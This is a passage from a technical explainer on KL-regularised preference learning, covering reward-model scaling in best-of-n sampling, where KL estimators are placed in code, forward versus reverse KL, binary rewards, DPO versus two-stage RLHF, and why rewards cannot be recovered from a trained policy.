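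Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest true reward reached by best-of-n sampling depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to fit the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward, fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting sampled answers to imitate the KL-regularised optimum gave similar results.

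The evidence that the highest reward grows slowly with M is strong, but the exact form of the growth is less certain. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger models with noiseless labels. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding data also added prompts, whereas the theory treats all comparisons alike. These fits concern the highest reward, not the distance at which it occurs, so the advice to let the KL budget grow with log M rests on the theory.

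One of their proofs also helps explain why true reward falls. If the fitted reward is the posterior mean, any policy that chooses answers using only the prompt and the comparisons has the same expected true reward as expected fitted reward. Optimising harder then cannot lower the true reward on average, even with little data and no KL penalty, provided the prior and the model of the raters are correct. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a fitted reward that differs from the posterior mean, as a maximum-likelihood reward does when it is too high for answers that raters have rarely compared.

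## When the reward reading and the distribution reading are equivalent

A penalised reward, a prior over answers and a game against an adversary all lead to the same formula, but whether two methods connected with that formula are equivalent depends on what one compares. They may share an objective, so they rank all policies in the same way, or a gradient, so each update moves the policy in the same direction. If they share only an optimum, they can produce different models when training stops early or the network cannot reach the optimum.

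### Folding the penalty into the reward

The RLHF objective is exactly the average, under the policy, of the modified reward from earlier sections:

r′(y) = r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

r′ changes with the policy, so it is not an ordinary reward function, and no fixed reward can replace it. If a policy that gives all three answers in the running example maximises a fixed reward, the three answers must have equal rewards, and then every other policy is just as good. Freezing r′ at the optimum makes the three rewards equal in this way. Freezing r′ at the start of training, when π = π_ref, makes it equal to r, and the best policy then always answers C.

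Training therefore has to keep recomputing r′. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, split the gradient into two terms:

∇E_π[r′] = E_π[r′·∇log π] + E_π[∇r′].

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats r′ as a fixed number for each sampled answer. The second term accounts for the change in r′. For the KL penalty it equals −β·E_π[∇log π], which is zero because the probabilities add up to one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm therefore follows the correct gradient if it holds r′ constant within each update and recalculates it afterwards.

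### Where the code puts the penalty

That cancellation depends on details of the implementation. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers. With w = π_ref/π, they are

K1 = −log w and K3 = w − 1 − log w.

Both have the right average, because w averages 1 over the policy's answers. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it.

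Developers can put either estimator in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimator acts as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimator but ignores how changes in the policy affect which answers are sampled. The true gradient of the KL divergence is the sum of these two parts, so using only one can give a wrong gradient even when the estimate of the divergence is right.

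For single-token answers, we can work out which penalty each version actually applies. The third column below gives the resulting optimum for A, B and C at β = 1.

| Version | Penalty that the gradient follows | Optimum | Language-model training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None on average | 0, 0, 1 | Often unstable |
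| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | None | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.27, 0.25, 0.48 | Stable |

When K3 is in the reward, the two divergences almost cancel near the reference model, so there is hardly any penalty. Further away, the second divergence rewards the policy for making answers less likely, and this extra reward grows without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero.

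Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with four values of β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse at every value. K1 in the loss has no effect on average but adds noise, and Llama's training became unstable at three of the four values.

K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO popularised, trained stably but gave worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the relative gains from using K1 in the reward with Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Part of this gap may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its direction, because a lower β improved both versions and the same β may not restrain the policy equally under different divergences.

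In large training runs, the policy often learns from answers that a slightly older copy of it generated. None of the four versions then has exactly the right gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable in tests where training without a penalty was unstable, so a penalty can be useful even when its gradient is approximately right.

### Forward KL and the same target

Generative distributional control minimises the forward divergence KL(π*‖π), where RLHF minimises the reverse divergence KL(π‖π*). Both are zero only when π = π*, so for a given target and a flexible policy the two methods share an optimum. (K3 in the loss also involves a forward KL divergence, but it measures distance from the reference model instead of the target, and so it has a different optimum.)

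The gradients differ. To reduce the forward divergence, training follows

E_π[(π*/π)·∇log π],

which looks like a policy gradient with π*/π as the reward. When the policy equals the reference model, this "reward" is 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C. Its average is 1. But its average is also 1 for every other policy that can give all three answers, because Σ π·(π*/π) = Σ π* = 1. Maximising it would therefore achieve nothing. The method works because it leaves out the second term of the gradient, E_π[∇(π*/π)], which would exactly cancel the first. Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors conclude that the method does not maximise this reward.

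One can still write the forward divergence as an average reward, since (π*/π)·log(π/π*) averages to −KL(π*‖π) under the policy. But almost any objective can be written this way if the reward may depend arbitrarily on the policy, so the rewriting explains very little. This supports the view in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that calling KL-regularised training reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

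Some techniques do carry over. Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, to make gradient estimates less noisy. For the forward divergence, the corresponding baseline is 1, so every weight is zero when the model matches the target. Korbak and colleagues found that subtracting this baseline made training more stable, especially with small batches, in experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text.

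Korbak argues in his thesis that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF. A paper he co-authored gives the example of requiring that half of all generated texts mention women, which no score for a single text expresses. The extra generality is in how a developer can specify the target, because for any target p that the reference model can produce, the reward β·log(p/π_ref) has p as its optimum. For example, if the reference model gives answer C with probability 0.1, and the developer wants C half the time without changing the ratio of A to B, the right reward at β = 1 is log 9 for C and 0 for the others. If the reference model gave C with probability 0.2, the right reward for C would be log 4. The developer therefore has to know the reference model's probabilities before writing the reward, whereas distribution matching starts from the desired proportion.

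### A policy that cannot reach the target

The shared optimum is less useful when the network cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this problem for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, which Dymetman calls the "filtered model".

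The target approaches the filtered model in only one direction of the KL divergence. In the running example, with B and C as the correct answers, KL(filtered model‖target) is log(1 + 1.5·e^(−1/β)), which falls from 0.44 at β = 1 to 0.00007 at β = 0.1. KL(target‖filtered model) is infinite for every β above zero, because the target gives A some probability and the filtered model gives it none. Ordinary language models give every text some probability, so KL(π‖filtered model) is also infinite for them and training cannot minimise it directly.

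For binary rewards, the RLHF objective is the share of correct answers minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). When β is small, a slightly higher share of correct answers can outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman compares two policies for a problem with five answers, three of them correct. The first is right 93% of the time and close to the filtered model, while the second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at such a small β, but training cannot reach it if the network cannot represent it.

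A network that writes one token at a time can easily memorise one correct answer. Reproducing the filtered model is harder, because each token's probability must reflect which continuations would be correct. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy conditions only on the second token when generating the third.

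| β | Entropy | Where the policy puts its probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | Spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 97% on the three sequences that repeat one token |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on a single sequence |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on a single sequence |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. The policy with the smallest forward divergence from the filtered model keeps much more of this variety, but it is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. With this network, a developer has to give up either variety or correctness, so the failure of the reverse divergence is not enough reason to prefer the forward one.

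Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model. Training still collapsed at small β because the early gradients pushed the policy towards a single answer. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Having the same optimum therefore does not guarantee the same result, even when the network can represent that optimum.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of divergence affects a language model. They took the filtered model as the target and used a family of divergences that approaches the forward KL as its parameter α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and measured its success on 200 held-out problems with one attempt and with 256.

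At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method tested. At α ≥ 0.995, it matched reinforcement learning methods on a single attempt. GRPO and training at α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but some hard problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Only three problems became unsolvable at α = 0.25.

The comparison across values of α is more informative than the comparison with GRPO because all the α runs had the same target. The standard GRPO runs used no KL penalty, so their objective did not favour the filtered model over any other fully correct policy. The α runs still did not perfectly isolate the effect of the divergence, because Kruszewski and colleagues capped very large weights to keep training stable, and this matters most at low α. The researchers also leave open whether the models differ because the network's best approximation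 changes with α or because training takes a different path, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

Li and colleagues report that forward KL and a related symmetric divergence improved success on both single and repeated attempts in mathematics and database queries. Dymetman cites this as support for changing the divergence. But Li and colleagues' method measures distance from the initial policy, so it changes the target as well as how training approaches it.

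### DPO and two-stage training

DPO and two-stage RLHF have different losses and gradients. They share an optimum if the policy and the reward model are flexible, the comparisons cover all the answers, and a finite best-fitting reward exists. The shared optimum is the best policy for the raters' true reward only if the raters also follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training when the models are less flexible but data are unlimited. They score each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training, because it does not pass the preferences through a faulty reward model. If only the policy is too limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO. When both are limited, the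 two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's policy, but otherwise either can do better.

A change to the running example shows why a limited policy hurts DPO. Let C be worth 10 instead of 2, and suppose the network cannot change the ratio of A to C, which stays at 6 to 1. It can only decide how often to answer B. At β = 1, the results are:

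| Policy | P(A), P(B), P(C) | True reward minus KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Two-stage training | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 1.32 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference model | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 1.22 |

Two-stage training first learns a reward of 10 for C, then finds that A and C together have an average reward of 1.43, more than B's reward of 1. DPO instead fits the policy to how often each answer wins. B beats A in most comparisons, and C's large advantage over B can only raise its win rate to almost 100%. DPO therefore moves the policy towards B, which ends up with a lower average reward than the reference model. Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers does not always close such a gap.

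The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model instead of human raters and a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. Two-stage training did better when the reward was accurate and half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak. These results agree with the theory, although the models are small and the researchers created the limitations deliberately.

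A gap can also appear when both models are flexible enough but data are scarce. A reward model only has to score complete answers, while a policy has to generate them token by token, so even its first token depends on both the reward and how the reference model would continue. The policy may therefore need to depend on many features even when the reward depends on only a few.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect the first token's contribution to the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error in the reward gaps of at most on the order of k·log(d)/n. For DPO, the error is at least on the order of d/n once n is roughly d² or more. With 10,000 features, 100 of them relevant, these bounds differ by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. However, achieving the better rate requires a search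 over sets of features that usually takes too much computation. The error bound for their efficient alternative shrinks only as 1/√n, so it does not establish an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies.

Their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons give more direct evidence. When data were scarce, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even though both started from the same model. Hu and colleagues found that weight decay makes the two methods differ. Real training nearly always includes some regularisation of this kind, which is another reason not to expect equal results in practice.

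### One policy, many priors and rewards

Even when all these conditions hold, we cannot recover the reward from the trained policy alone, because the implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) also depends on β and the reference model. In the running example, the optimum at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Each row below gives a combination of β, reference model and rewards that produces exactly this policy, with rewards measured relative to A's.

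| Prior over A, B, C | Rewards of A, B, C |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.31, 0.21 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, −0.79, −1.58 |
| 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0, 0, 0 |

The best answer is C in the first row, B in the second and A in the third. In the last row, all answers have the same reward, and the output distribution is just the prior. Inferring a reward from a model's outputs alone therefore requires assuming a prior, and that assumption can change even which answer has the highest inferred reward.

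The four descriptions share more than an optimum. Expanding the objective gives

E_π[r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)] + β·H(π),

so only the sum r + β·log π_ref matters. In all four rows this sum is the same up to a constant. The objectives therefore have the same gradients, and training from the same starting weights would produce the same model. Watching the whole training run would not reveal which description the developers had in mind.

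The descriptions give different probabilities when β changes, because β sets the weight of the prior relative to the reward. At β = 0.5, the first row gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, while the second gives 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35. Preference data can also distinguish them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose C over A 88% of the time with the rewards in the first row, but only 55% of the time with those in the second.

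The same ambiguity arises when the reward is uncertain. When C was worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, averaging the two optimal policies gave the same policy as optimising for a known reward of 2.37 for C. The spread of a policy's answers therefore cannot show whether its developers averaged over several rewards or used only one.

The table sets out what each pair of methods or descriptions shares. "Flexible" means able to represent the optimum.

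| Comparison | Objective | Gradient | Optimum | Result of finite training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit KL penalty and K1 in the reward | Same | Same on average, with samples from the current policy | Same | Same apart from sampling noise |
| K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss | Different in effect | Different | Different | Different |
| Reverse and forward KL to one target, flexible policy | Different | Different | Same | Can differ |
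| Reverse and forward KL to one target, limited policy | Different | Different | Usually different | Usually different |
| DPO and two-stage training, flexible models, full coverage and a finite best-fitting reward | Different | Different | Same | Can differ |
| DPO and two-stage training, limited policy or reward model | Different | Different | Can differ | Can differ |
| Two pairs of prior and reward with the same β and target | Same up to a constant | Same | Same | Same |
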